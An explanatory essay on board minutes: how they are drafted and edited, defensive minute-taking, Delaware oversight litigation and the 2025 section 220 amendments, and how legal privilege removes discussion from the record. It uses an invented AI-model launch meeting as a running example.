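# Defensive minute-taking and what board minutes can show about how risks were weighed

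## What board minutes are and how they are made

Board minutes are the approved written summary of a meeting of a company's directors or of one of their committees. The directors together form the board, which is legally responsible for how the company is run, oversees its managers and makes the largest decisions itself. A committee is a smaller group of directors who look closely at one subject, such as audit or risk, and then decide or make a recommendation to the full board. Many directors do not work at the company day to day, so they depend heavily on the board pack, the papers and slides they receive before a meeting. The company secretary is the officer who manages the board's procedure and usually writes the minutes. In some companies the secretary is also the in-house lawyer.

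Minutes are a company's own record of what its board decided, and they may be the only account of the meeting that an outsider sees. A judge, a bank examiner or an inspector at an AI company who wants to learn years later how the directors weighed a risk will probably start with the minutes. How much they can learn depends on who wrote the minutes, who changed them, and what other records survive.

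### The legal minimum

The law requires companies to keep board minutes but leaves their content almost entirely open. In Australia, under section 251A of the *Corporations Act 2001*, a company must enter the "proceedings and resolutions" of directors' meetings in a minute book within one month. The chair of that meeting or of the next one must sign them within a reasonable time. Failure to comply is an offence even if nobody was at fault, and a signed minute counts as evidence of what happened unless someone proves otherwise. In the UK, section 248 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to record minutes of "all proceedings" at directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years. Officers in default can be fined. The Act does not define "proceedings", as the law firm Penningtons notes in *Why board minutes matter*. Delaware, the US state where many large companies incorporate,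 has even fewer requirements. Under section 142(a) of its corporation law, in FindLaw's copy, one officer must have the duty to record the proceedings "in a book to be kept for that purpose". Jackson and Dockery, writing for in-house lawyers, call Delaware's provisions on minutes "spare" and find no other requirement in the statute to keep them.

None of these three provisions mentions reasons, questions, objections or the evidence before the directors. In *Minutes of directors' meetings*, the Australian barristers Hogan-Doran and Gration (2025) found surprisingly little case law on how much detail minutes need. The summary that lawyers cite most often comes from a New South Wales judge, who drew on textbooks in 1991 to say that minutes seldom give reasons and normally leave out speeches and arguments. He said they should record significant incidents, such as one director knocking another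 unconscious at the meeting. Hogan-Doran and Gration think practice has moved on, and that modern minutes should contain the key points of discussion and, where appropriate, the reasons for a decision. This is professional advice, and a company that ignores it has not clearly broken the law.

### From the meeting to the file

Board minutes are often partly written before the meeting. AICD and Governance Institute of Australia's *Joint statement on board minutes* (2019), from the Australian bodies for directors and for governance professionals, describes secretaries who prepare a "shell" containing the agenda items, some introductory text and draft resolutions, then add their notes during the meeting. For corporate transactions, lawyers often supply the whole minute in advance. ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), from the UK's professional body for company secretaries, accepts this as long as the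 secretary checks the text against what happened and adds any substantial discussion. It also states that the meeting "should be held and not fabricated".

Minutes drafted before a meeting can include a statement that directors considered a point nobody raised. They can also omit objections, because the draft already contains the resolution management hoped for, while any objection has to be added. The law firm Freshfields, reviewing recent UK cases in *Board minutes* (2024), reports that courts give less weight to minutes that lawyers obviously prepared in advance, and even less to standard wording repeated from one set of minutes to the next.

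The first real selection happens at the meeting, when the secretary takes notes. In Governance Institute of Australia's *Survey on the practice of minutes* (2018), which 260 of its members answered, 95 per cent of respondents said that minutes should not be a verbatim record. Secretaries leave some remarks out of their notes because the speaker adds "not for the minutes". ICSA says that a purist would keep such matters out of the meeting altogether, but that secretaries have to accept the phrase. Academics who interviewed senior Australian company secretaries for The Conversation found that some saw themselves as a "filter" for what went on record.

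Secretaries told ICSA that turning notes into a first draft takes at least as long as the meeting, and often two or three times as long. By convention, the draft is in reported speech and attributes discussion to the board as a whole. Names, tone and order are mostly lost at this point. If a director pressed the same question three times, this may be recorded only as "the board discussed" or "the board enquired", two of the wordings that AICD and Governance Institute of Australia suggest. Reasons can be lost too, because a minute may save space by referring to the board paper instead of repeating it. Management usually wrote that paper before any director had objected to anything, so it gives management's reasons for proposing the decision and not any others the directors may have had.

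The draft then goes out for comment. A secretary may send technical passages to the executive who presented them, sometimes before the chair has seen the draft. There is a good case for this, since secretaries do misunderstand technical material, but it also means that an executive whose proposal was criticised may edit the account of the criticism. Under the editing rule that Governance Institute of Australia put to its members, the secretary's notes take precedence, and nobody may insert a point that was not made or delete one that was. Only one respondent disagreed. Another remarked that the chief executive may have views on "what is a key issue to record". The rule does not settle disputes about which points matter enough to record, and it is easier to defend leaving out a point as minor than deleting it as false.

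ICSA describes UK companies with US listings whose American lawyers go through the board minutes because an opponent in a lawsuit might one day obtain them. Lawyers may cut detail for that reason, or move legal advice into a separate annex to protect privilege, the legal right to withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice.

The chair has the most influence over the final minutes. Most organisations agree the draft with the chair before it goes to the other directors, and according to Hogan-Doran and Gration, many Australian companies show it to the chair and the chief executive first. A chair can restore a point that an executive wanted removed, or soften one that reflects badly on the meeting. One respondent told ICSA that "directors try to include (or remove) content to make themselves look better", and that a secretary needs the chair's support to resist them.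 If the chair wants the change, the secretary has little to rely on except an editing procedure that the whole board agreed beforehand, which another respondent recommended.

Approval usually comes at the next board meeting, often weeks later. Directors can ask for corrections, but they are working from memory and from a text that the chair has already endorsed. One Australian secretary told the Governance Institute of Australia survey that changes after the chair's review are "very rare". Approval therefore protects fairly well against a false statement that somebody remembers and cares about, but it is probably much less effective against omissions, since a director has to notice that something is missing. By then the directors may also know how the decision turned out, which can tempt them to revise the minute. ICSA advises leaving the original minute alone and dealing with later events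 in a marked note or in the minutes of the next meeting.

Most secretaries destroy their notes once the board has approved the minutes. Roughly two-thirds of participants in ICSA's research do so, and ICSA recommends doing it promptly because notes can surface in litigation. In the Australian survey, 62 per cent kept notes only until the minutes were signed or approved, and about 10 per cent kept them indefinitely. The US law firm Dorsey went further in 2005, advising that directors' own notes and all drafts should also be destroyed, leaving only the minutes, a clean copy of the board pack and any documents that the minutes mention. The exception is when litigation is pending or likely, because destroying papers that a court will need can be a crime, as Hogan-Doran and Gration point out. They also note that comments on a draft are business records, so an e-mail asking for a sentence to be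 removed may still exist after the notes that would have supported the sentence have been destroyed.

Software that transcribes meetings complicates this routine. Hogan-Doran and Gration warn that a stored transcript would likely be admissible in court and might contradict the signed minutes, so a company that uses the software has to decide what to do with the transcripts.

### Short form, long form, and who reads them

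Short-form minutes contain little beyond decisions, while long-form minutes also summarize the discussion and the reasons. According to *On the 'long and the short' of board minutes*, an excerpt from a 2014 guide by the American Society of Corporate Secretaries & Governance Professionals, the short form is concise and gives an opponent in court fewer words to misconstrue, but it contains no reasoning and does nothing to demonstrate diligence. The long form gives a clearer picture of the deliberation and can help directors defend a decision. American companies historically preferred the short form, but some have moved away from it as lawsuits over board decisions increased. The Australian bodies recommend a "happy medium". Among their members who responded to a survey, 52 per cent agreed that minutes should include reasons and sufficient background, and another 30 per cent answered "yes, but".

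The first readers of board minutes are the directors, including those who missed the meeting or join the board later, and the managers who carry out the decisions. About half of the respondents to the Governance Institute of Australia survey named auditors as the main secondary users, and 80 per cent give auditors full access and a copy. A third of respondents would give regulators full access, while others would first check the regulator's legal powers or take advice. Supervisors, the public authorities that examine a firm continuously or repeatedly, often ask for minutes as a matter of routine. Australian shareholders have no general right to see minutes, but in Delaware a shareholder can make a books-and-records demand, a request to inspect company records that often comes before a lawsuit. Courts read minutes when a case depends on what the directors knew or did. Lenders and potential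 buyers of the company sometimes see them too.

### An invented launch meeting

In this invented example, the seven-member board of an AI developer spends 50 minutes discussing whether to release a new model, Model M. The safety lead reports that two of the nine planned tests are unfinished. One director asks for a two-week delay. The chief executive cites a rival's launch. The company's counsel gives legal advice. The board then approves the release on the date management proposed, and nobody votes against it.

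A short-form minute of this might read:

> *Release of Model M.* The Board received a paper from management and a report from the safety lead. Following discussion, the Board resolved to approve the release.

A long-form minute might read:

> *Release of Model M.* The Board considered management's paper. The safety lead reported that seven of the nine planned tests were complete. A director asked for a delay of two weeks. The Chief Executive referred to a competitor's launch. Counsel gave legal advice, which appears in a privileged annex. Following discussion, the Board resolved to approve the release on the date proposed by management.

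Both minutes are accurate. A reader of the short one could not learn that any test was unfinished unless the board pack survives and mentions it. The long one contains the main facts but doesn't explain why the request for a delay failed. Perhaps the directors thought the two tests unimportant, or the safety lead was content to go ahead, or the rival's launch decided the matter. Neither version records that the item took 50 minutes. Dorsey suggests that companies consider recording the time spent on an item, while AICD and Governance Institute of Australia advise against it because a long discussion is not necessarily a good one. That is true, but an outside reader would still like to know how long the item took.

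The director who asked for a delay was making a challenge, which means questioning or objecting to what management says or proposes. The word is "not a term of art", as Hogan-Doran and Gration put it, and covers everything from a request for clarification to open dissatisfaction with management. Dissent means disagreeing with the other directors' decision, and no one in the invented meeting formally dissented. Minute-takers usually honour a director's request to record dissent, but whether to record a challenge is largely a matter of judgment.

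### Defensive minute-taking and its results

Defensive minute-taking means writing minutes chiefly to protect the company and its directors from later readers. Guidance published by ACC, the US association of in-house lawyers, comes close to recommending it. It advises preparing minutes with outside scrutiny in mind, stressing actions over the substance of discussion, and being wary of detail that someone could misinterpret. AICD and Governance Institute of Australia say that minutes "should not be drafted defensively", but in the same statement they advise boards to keep in mind the business judgment rule, which protects directors who decide honestly and on proper information. The line between defensive and non-defensive minutes is blurry. A secretary who writes out the reasons for a decision to protect the directors may well leave a better record than one who had no reader in mind.

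The effect of the protective habit on the text matters more to a later reader. The habit can produce *sparse* minutes, which leave out nearly all of the discussion, as the short-form minute of the launch does. It can produce *sanitized* minutes, which look fuller but omit or soften the awkward parts. For example, "The safety lead reported that seven planned tests were complete" is true but omits the other two tests and any mention of a delay. It can also produce *padded* minutes, which add phrases to prove diligence, such as "After extensive deliberation, and having carefully considered all relevant risks, the Board resolved to approve the release." A minute can be both sanitized and padded.

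Some of these faults are easier to spot than others. A sparse minute is obviously sparse, so the reader can look for other evidence. Padding is often recognisable, especially when the same sentence follows every item. A well-made sanitized minute gives no sign that anything is missing, and the reader can only find out from the board pack, an early draft, the secretary's notes or someone who was in the room.

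## How lawsuits and legal advice shape what is written

Lawyers who review the minutes of a large American company usually consider how they would read to a lawyer for shareholders who are thinking of suing the directors in Delaware. If the shareholders sue, a judge may decide whether the case goes ahead based largely on the minutes, before any director has testified. This process explains much of the drafting advice that American companies receive.

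### From a harm to a lawsuit

A case usually starts with a harm that costs the company money, such as a dangerous product or a large fine. A shareholder may blame the directors, but the claim against them belongs to the company, which the directors run. The shareholder therefore sues on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and has to convince the judge that the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. The complaint must support this with specific facts, not just suspicion. The shareholder has to find those facts before discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions.

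Before filing a derivative suit, shareholders can demand a company's books and records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (Strine, 2024) describes this demand as their only way to obtain non-public information at that stage, and notes that Delaware's courts have long urged shareholders to use it. Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware who now works with the law firm Wachtell Lipton, wrote two of the main decisions on minutes as a judge. In *Goldstein v. Denner*, a dispute about the sale of a company, the demand produced board presentations and some electronic messages as well as minutes, according to *Lessons from the Goldstein Opinion* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022).

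The shareholder's lawyers then write the complaint from these records, and the directors ask the judge to dismiss it. At this stage the judge must draw all reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. The directors cannot yet give evidence, so a director who remembers an hour's argument about the danger must rely on the minutes or board papers to show that it happened. A dismissal normally ends the case. Otherwise, the shareholder gets discovery, and Strine puts the typical settlement value of such a case at seven figures.

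### The duty of oversight

Many of these suits claim that directors breached their duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach it if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Having a bad system is not a breach. In *Stone*, the company had paid $50 million in fines after employees failed to comply with bank secrecy law, but the directors won because the board had put procedures in place and received periodic reports. Delaware judges have said that a claim for breach of this duty may be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

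Directors therefore only have to have tried. At the start of a case, though, the evidence that they tried is almost entirely on paper.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* is the best-known case in which board minutes lacked evidence of oversight. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder inspected the company's records and sued. Strine (2019) describes what those records contained. Regulators had found problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping from a pipe into ice cream cartons. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the minutes of the board's January, February and March 2014 meetings do not mention them. The April minutes state that "plant operations were discussed briefly" and that an executive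 passed on a good report from the Texas environmental regulator. In September the same executive told the board that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The minutes contain nothing else about food safety until the company began recalling products in February 2015.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular government inspections, so that court thought the shareholder was complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that those controls belonged to management and were not evidence of what the board did. The records contained no sign of a board committee on food safety, a regular place for it on the board's agenda, or a rule requiring managers to report on it. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes little except ice cream. The Supreme Court held that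 one could reasonably infer from these gaps that the board had made no effort to oversee food safety.

The ruling only allowed the case to proceed. The court did not find that the directors had ignored food safety, and the minutes alone could not have settled that. A board that nobody told about the tests would produce minutes with no mention of listeria, but so would a board that heard about them in a conversation the secretary left out. I still think the pattern is somewhat informative, because the minutes recorded good news about the plants twice in 2014 but never mentioned ten bad test results.

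In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), which followed two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim that Boeing's board had failed to oversee airplane safety. The judge concluded that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) described the decision as a reminder to oversee safety and, "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes", to document the oversight in a form that the company can produce to shareholders. Weil put documentation first only for the purposes of litigation, but its advice still shows how quickly the firm drew a lesson about record-keeping from a ruling about safety.

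### The inference from silence

In both cases the court relied partly on the inference that anything missing from the minutes did not happen. A court can draw this inference most easily at the start of a case, because the judge must then favour the shareholder and has little besides the company's own records. If a company blacks out part of its minutes to protect privilege, the court can draw the inference from what remains readable.

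Omissions from the minutes also hurt directors when they later testify. If a director says at trial that a certain risk weighed heavily with the board, but the minutes do not mention it, Strine writes that the director will be asked why an important risk was left out and why a careful director voted to approve the minutes. In one 2010 case, a judge blocked a merger partly because a committee's minutes mentioned none of the factors that, according to the directors, made certain discrepancies in a valuation unimportant.

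There is a good argument for courts to infer that a board did not discuss what its minutes leave out. Companies control what goes into their minutes, and a court that accepted every later recollection would reward the ones that wrote least. But an omission is weak evidence of what happened in the room, because secretaries leave things out for ordinary reasons and most professional guidance tells them to. The Walt Disney Company's minutes contained no discussion of important questions about the employment contract of Michael Ovitz, a senior executive, and in 2003 this helped shareholders defeat the directors' motion to dismiss. The directors eventually won, after four years of discovery and a long trial. An inspector who used the courts' rule would sometimes conclude that a board had ignored a risk when it had discussed the risk but not recorded the discussion.

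Minutes that do mention a risk can help directors defend against claims that they failed to oversee it. General Motors sold cars with unsafe ignition switches, several people died, and the company lost more than $1 billion. A judge still dismissed the oversight claim in 2015, citing board and committee records as evidence that the directors had made an effort. In a 2023 case about the insurer ProAssurance, the minutes and presentations contained so much about the relevant risks that the shareholders stopped arguing that the board had failed to monitor them and argued instead that it had ignored warnings. The judge treated the warnings in these documents as evidence that the directors had paid attention, and added that their decision not to set aside more money had broken no law.

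Directors can escape liability for an enormous company failure if the records contain regular reports on the risk involved. The legal test is whether the board made an effort, and a board can do that and still decide badly. Regular reports establish only that the directors had information about the risk, not how they weighed it.

### Minutes approved late

Judges also look at when the board approved its minutes. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Netsmart Technologies, Inc., Shareholders Litigation* (2007) concerned the $115 million sale of a small software company. According to Wachtell Lipton's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Defects in Board Process* (2007), the court found that independent directors had breached their duties by approaching only private equity firms and not strategic buyers, which are companies that might have wanted Netsmart as part of their own business.

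A special committee of Netsmart's board handled the company's sale. On 21 December 2006, after shareholders had sued, the committee approved the minutes of ten meetings at once, the earliest from 10 August. Duane Morris' *In re Netsmart Technologies, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2007) reports that Netsmart filed its preliminary proxy statement, the document explaining the deal to shareholders, on the same day. The judge, Strine, said the "tardy, omnibus consideration" of the minutes was "not confidence-inspiring". There were no minutes for one board meeting in May.

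Judges distrust minutes finalized after a lawsuit begins, because a long delay worsens the problems of memory and hindsight that affect any approval of minutes, and because the directors may have read the plaintiffs' arguments by then. In a 2019 case, the court gave such minutes no presumptive weight and used them only as a summary of the defendants' position.

An outside reader can easily check whether a board approved its minutes before or after an accident, complaint or inspection made the subject awkward. The approval date is usually in the minutes of a later meeting. Prompt approval proves much less than late approval, because a board can approve a misleading minute on time.

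### What lawyers tell boards to write

Law firms have turned these cases into drafting rules. Nijjar, Parker and Rosenello (2022), writing for the law firm Skadden, end *The Angel's in the Details* by observing that carefully prepared minutes give "the board's side of the story". Each of the rules has a sensible reason, but most of them make the minutes less informative to an outside reader.

When directors comment or ask questions, Nijjar and colleagues advise describing the issues and the information the board received in general terms, without naming the directors or recording their specific questions. Strine gives similar advice, even for long-form minutes. If minutes name some of the directors, he argues, the others appear to have sat in silence. And the more the minutes resemble a transcript, the harder it is for directors to testify credibly about anything the minutes leave out. But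 an outsider assessing a director's challenge needs these details, such as whether the only director with technical expertise raised the objection, whether she repeated it after a poor answer, and whether she got an answer at all.

Some lawyers allow exceptions to the practice of leaving names out. In *The Role of Minutes in Protecting Companies and Their Directors*, published by Private Company Director, Ken Najder of the law firm Jones Walker accepts that names may be appropriate for dissenting votes or views, for a contribution that fundamentally affected an important decision, or when a director asks for it. A director who wants later readers to see an objection should therefore ask the secretary to record it. Many directors who ask hard questions will not think to do this, or will find it too awkward.

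Lawyers much prefer to record topics, advisers and papers. A list of what the board received is the simplest evidence that the directors informed themselves, as the business judgment rule requires. An outsider can learn from such a list that an adviser spoke, but often not what the adviser recommended or whether the board followed the recommendation. The vagueness about legal advice is deliberate. Nijjar and colleagues prefer to write that a lawyer was "providing legal advice" on a matter instead of "advising the board" to do something, because privilege may not cover business advice from a lawyer.

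How much detail to include depends partly on how a trial lawyer could use it later. For significant matters, Najder recommends a "Goldilocks" approach, with enough detail to show a thorough process but not so much that directors can't add to the account when they testify. He would write more about mergers, internal investigations and other matters likely to attract lawsuits, and less about routine reports and "highly sensitive matters", which for him include personnel and strategy. For executive sessions, the part of a meeting that directors usually hold without management, he suggests a bare-bones summary. Directors probably speak most frankly about the chief executive in these sessions, so the minutes are likely to have the least detail where an inspector would most want it. A decision to launch a product could reasonably be recorded in more detail or less, since it is a matter of strategy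 and may also end in a lawsuit.

Najder repeats the usual advice to destroy notes and drafts once the board has approved the minutes, and would discard any recording as well. He warns that directors' own notes make it harder for the minutes to serve as the sole record of the discussion, and may let plaintiffs "shop" for the version of events they prefer. Notes are also the best check on the minutes, although a hurried note can mislead. Once they are destroyed, nobody can compare the final wording with what the secretary first wrote down. Strine criticizes companies that shred their advisers' presentations after meetings, and recommends storing every presentation with the minutes. This would help outsiders a great deal, because the presentations contain the evidence that the minutes only mention.

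Another rule is that public statements should match the minutes. Nijjar and colleagues advise using the minutes as a guide when drafting disclosures to shareholders, since any discrepancy could lead shareholders to claim that the company misled them. This makes honest disclosure more likely, but a proxy statement that agrees with the minutes does little to confirm them, because the company's lawyers may have written one from the other.

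### Section 220 since 2025

Until recently, thin minutes could also lead a court to order a company to give shareholders its directors' emails. In a 2019 case in which the software company Palantir resisted a demand for emails, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a company that documents its actions in minutes, resolutions and official letters will usually have to produce only those. A company that conducts formal business by email cannot use that choice to keep information from shareholders. The Court of Chancery had already ordered Yahoo to hand over informal documents in 2016, partly because one committee's official record for an important month was "decidedly sparse". In 2023, the Court of Chancery refused a broad request for emails and texts from the software company Zendesk, whose minutes and presentations already covered the sale process in detail.

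The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), usually known as SB 21, changed this arrangement. It defines "books and records" as a fixed list:

- the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws
- minutes of shareholder meetings, and communications to shareholders generally, from the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action by the board or a committee
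- materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken"
- annual financial statements for the past three years
- certain agreements with shareholders, and questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

A shareholder must act in good faith and for a proper purpose, describe that purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and ask only for records specifically related to the purpose. The company may black out unrelated passages. It may also require the shareholder to agree that everything in the records counts as part of any later complaint, so the judge can read passages the shareholder's lawyers chose not to quote. The new rules do not apply to demands made on or before 17 February 2025.

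The list has two exceptions. If the company does not have certain records, including board minutes, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", to the extent the shareholder's purpose requires. The court may also order other specific records, such as emails, if the shareholder shows a compelling need for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. That standard is hard to meet for someone who has not seen the documents.

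The first exception gives companies an obvious reason to keep minutes, but it is less clear whether it gives them a reason to keep good ones. A company whose minutes contain only two lines on a dangerous product still has minutes, so on a literal reading the exception does not apply to it. Its shareholders would have to show a compelling need, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept thin minutes as proof of one. The exception for missing records also leaves out board materials, so it does not apply to a company that has thrown away its board packs. The list may also not cover a safety paper that the board received for information only, since the board may have taken no action in connection with it.

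The Act does not change the inference from silence, so a board whose minutes omit a central risk is still legally exposed. Under the new rules, the safest minutes are probably those that mention every important topic but reveal little about any of them, because a shareholder cannot cite an omission and the emails that might contradict the minutes are now harder to get.

It is still uncertain how far judges will accept this literal reading. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 against a constitutional challenge on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The case concerned a different part of the Act, which protects certain transactions involving conflicts of interest, and the court stated that the section 220 amendments were "not implicated". Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, in *New Day, New Rules*, describe both parts as fully operational and attribute the small number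 of significant opinions so far to the long appeal. The first notable ruling they cite, *Ayers v. Foley* from June 2026, interprets the rules on disinterested directors. They expected rulings on section 220 to follow.

### Whether fuller minutes protect directors

Strine's essay answers lawyers who think that writing less is safer. He argues that courts dismiss more claims when minutes contain the "material factors" the board considered and refer to the papers it read. Such minutes also help directors remember what happened and make their testimony more believable. They can persuade regulators that enforcement is unnecessary, and the most effective plaintiffs' lawyers not to pursue the case. He thinks they improve decisions too, because a board that reviews a careful draft at its next meeting can notice a question that nobody answered.

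Strine supports the first part of his argument well, citing a series of decisions in which informative minutes helped directors and another in which silence in the minutes harmed them. His claims about regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers rest on his extensive experience, but he offers no figures. Boards that keep careful minutes may also be more careful in general, in which case their oversight of the company deserves some of the credit. Strine himself warns that the cases that reach court are a biased sample of corporate decisions.

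His argument is a good reason to record more than the bare resolution, but a much weaker reason to record disagreement. The minutes he recommends cover the subjects discussed, the considerations that arose, the documents, the people present and the result. For companies with few resources, he suggests high-quality short-form minutes that do not try to "characterize the views or statements of any particular director". If one director wanted a delay and six did not, minutes that list "the timing of the release" among the considerations would probably satisfy him, and they would also satisfy a court asking whether the board had made an effort.

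Recording the objection itself could help or hurt the directors in court. It could help, as the warnings in ProAssurance's papers did, by proving that the directors knew about a danger and thought about it, and it is most useful if the minutes also explain what the board did in response. An objection with no recorded response could support the second kind of *Caremark* claim, that the directors knew of a problem and consciously did nothing. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to include the topic and leave out the disagreement. None of the decisions Strine discusses depended on a failure to record which director disagreed or how strongly.

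The law rewards a fuller record, but mainly of process. A reader can learn from such a record which subjects came up and which papers to ask for. But the law gives lawyers little reason to preserve who objected, on what grounds, and why the others were not persuaded, which an inspector would need to know to see how the board weighed a risk. The length of an entry is also a poor guide to how long the board discussed the item. Strine describes companies whose minutes give a short paragraph to a merger that the board discussed for an hour, and two and a half pages to a tax matter that took five minutes, because the company had the tax text drafted before the meeting.

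Applying this advice, counsel might edit the Model M minute as follows:

> *Release of Model M.* The Board received management's paper and the safety lead's report on testing. Counsel provided legal advice. The Board discussed the status of testing, the timing of release and competitive conditions. After considering these matters, the Board resolved to approve the release.

The unfinished tests are now part of "status", and the request for a delay is part of "timing".

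## How privilege takes discussion out of the readable record

The sentence "Counsel provided legal advice" in the Model M minute shows only that a lawyer gave advice. She may have explained a licence term or warned that releasing a model with two unfinished tests would look reckless to a jury. Any account of how the directors weighed the risk should include such a warning, whether or not they followed it, but the company can lawfully withhold it from nearly every outsider.

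### What privilege covers

In US law, privilege applies to companies as well as individuals, and to in-house lawyers as well as outside ones. An opponent cannot overcome it by proving a strong need for the information, according to *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a memorandum by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms that takes the banks' side in a dispute with their regulators. Privilege does not protect advice the client sought in order to commit a crime or fraud.

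Privilege covers what the client and the lawyer told each other, but not the facts they discussed. Suppose the safety lead emails counsel to say that two of the nine tests are unfinished, and asks whether the company could be sued. The company may withhold the email, but it still has to answer if a court asks how many tests were complete. Privilege also doesn't cover business advice from a lawyer, such as counsel telling the board that a rival's launch makes it worth moving quickly.

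Companies have tried to widen the protection by putting lawyers in charge of ordinary work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how Premera Blue Cross, a US health insurer, tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before hackers broke into its systems. The court rejected this because the audits were normal business functions, even though Premera had delegated their supervision to counsel. It added that a draft report sent to counsel for legal advice would be privileged. By the same reasoning, the tests an AI developer runs before every release are probably not privileged, even if lawyers supervise them, but counsel's memo about the results probably is.

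A separate rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Board minutes rarely qualify, since the company would have written them anyway.

### When legal and business talk mix

Directors rarely keep legal questions apart from commercial ones. "Could we defend this release?" is a question about liability, but the answer depends on how safe the model is and may change the launch date. US courts commonly decide whether such a mixed communication is privileged by asking whether its primary purpose was legal advice. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, adopted that test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). The appeals court in Washington, D.C. had applied a broader test to a defence contractor's internal investigation in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). It required only that legal advice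 be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, and upheld privilege even though federal rules required the contractor to have a compliance programme. The Supreme Court heard the Ninth Circuit case in January 2023 but dismissed it without choosing between the tests.

The choice of test could matter a lot to AI developers. If a law requires a company to assess a model's risks before release, any discussion of those risks is partly a discussion of whether the company is obeying the law. Under the more generous test, counsel could claim that legal advice was a significant purpose of most of a meeting about those risks, but the claim would be weaker under the primary-purpose test. Under either test, the company should normally black out only the legal passages of a document if it can separate them from the rest.

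Courts infer a report's purpose partly from how the work was arranged, and companies can change some of those arrangements without changing the work itself. In disputes over reports on cyberattacks, judges have looked at who hired the technical experts, who paid them and who received their findings. After a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, one lawyer began advising clients to pay such experts from the legal budget instead of the IT budget, the lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues.

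### How a minute loses its reasons

Minutes are not privileged just because a lawyer attended the meeting or drafted them. *Board minutes under the microscope*, a guide for boards by the law firm Kennedys, calls the belief that they are one of the most common misconceptions about minutes. The firm warns that if minutes include the substance of legal advice, the company may lose privilege over that advice or have to fight for it. It therefore recommends that the secretary note only that counsel advised on a subject, and that the sensitive analysis go into a separate memo or be given orally by counsel.

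Suppose counsel told the Model M meeting that an early release would be hard to defend, and the directors argued about the two-week delay partly in those terms. The secretary notes that counsel advised, and moves what she said to the annex. Some of the argument stays in the minute. When an outsider asks for the minute, the company's lawyers black out the remaining legal content, along with any discussion they consider inseparable from it. The outsider might receive this:

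> *Release of Model M.* The Board received management's paper and the safety lead's report on testing. Counsel advised the Board on the release. [Redacted: privileged.] The Board resolved to approve the release.

The redaction may cover only a reference to counsel's opinion, or it may also cover the director's request for a delay, and the outsider can't tell which. The company has no right to withhold her request as privileged unless she was asking for legal advice or repeating it. In a lawsuit, the other side can challenge a redaction and a judge can read the passage in private. An evaluator working under a contract can get that kind of review only if the contract names someone to do it.

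If counsel gives advice orally and nobody notes the substance, there may be no document to request or challenge, as there would be with a memo. The only remaining evidence is then what the people in the room remember.

### Why the law protects these conversations

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court justified privilege on the grounds that it encourages clients to speak fully and frankly to their lawyers, who can then help them obey the law. A safety lead who suspects that a release would break a regulation should be able to ask counsel before the launch without creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Without privilege, some people would not ask. Paul Atkins, then a commissioner of the SEC, the US securities regulator, warned in 2008 that government pressure on companies to give up privilege would make employees less candid and internal investigations less trustworthy.

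Federal prosecutors had been applying that kind of pressure. Before 2006 they routinely asked companies to waive privilege and counted their willingness to do so when deciding whether to charge them. After criticism from former officials and industry groups, the Department of Justice restricted the practice in 2006, and in 2008 it stopped prosecutors from offering credit for waivers. Companies now earn credit by disclosing the relevant facts. Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms conclude that other agencies can also manage without privileged papers. That is fair for an investigator who wants to know what happened, but it is harder for an inspector to learn why a board accepted a risk, because one of the board's reasons may be privileged legal advice even when the facts about the model are fully available.

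The justification for privilege covers requests for legal advice, but not bringing a lawyer into a technical discussion mainly to keep the results from outsiders, or asking technical staff not to write their results down.

### What lawyers did in breach investigations

When hackers break into a company's systems, the company's lawyers often hire and direct the forensic firm that investigates. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people involved in this work, including 23 lawyers as well as forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The researchers found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved law firms and public rankings of cybersecurity practices.

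None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half said they normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to list "all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed court rulings in 2020, including the one against Capital One, that made them doubt they could keep these reports privileged. One of them had reports written in about 75 per cent of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25 per cent afterwards.

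Lawyers also edited the reports that forensic firms did write. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days negotiating with lawyers who did not want him to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers objected to written recommendations, because a client that received nine and adopted three would look negligent if one of the other six could have prevented the next attack.

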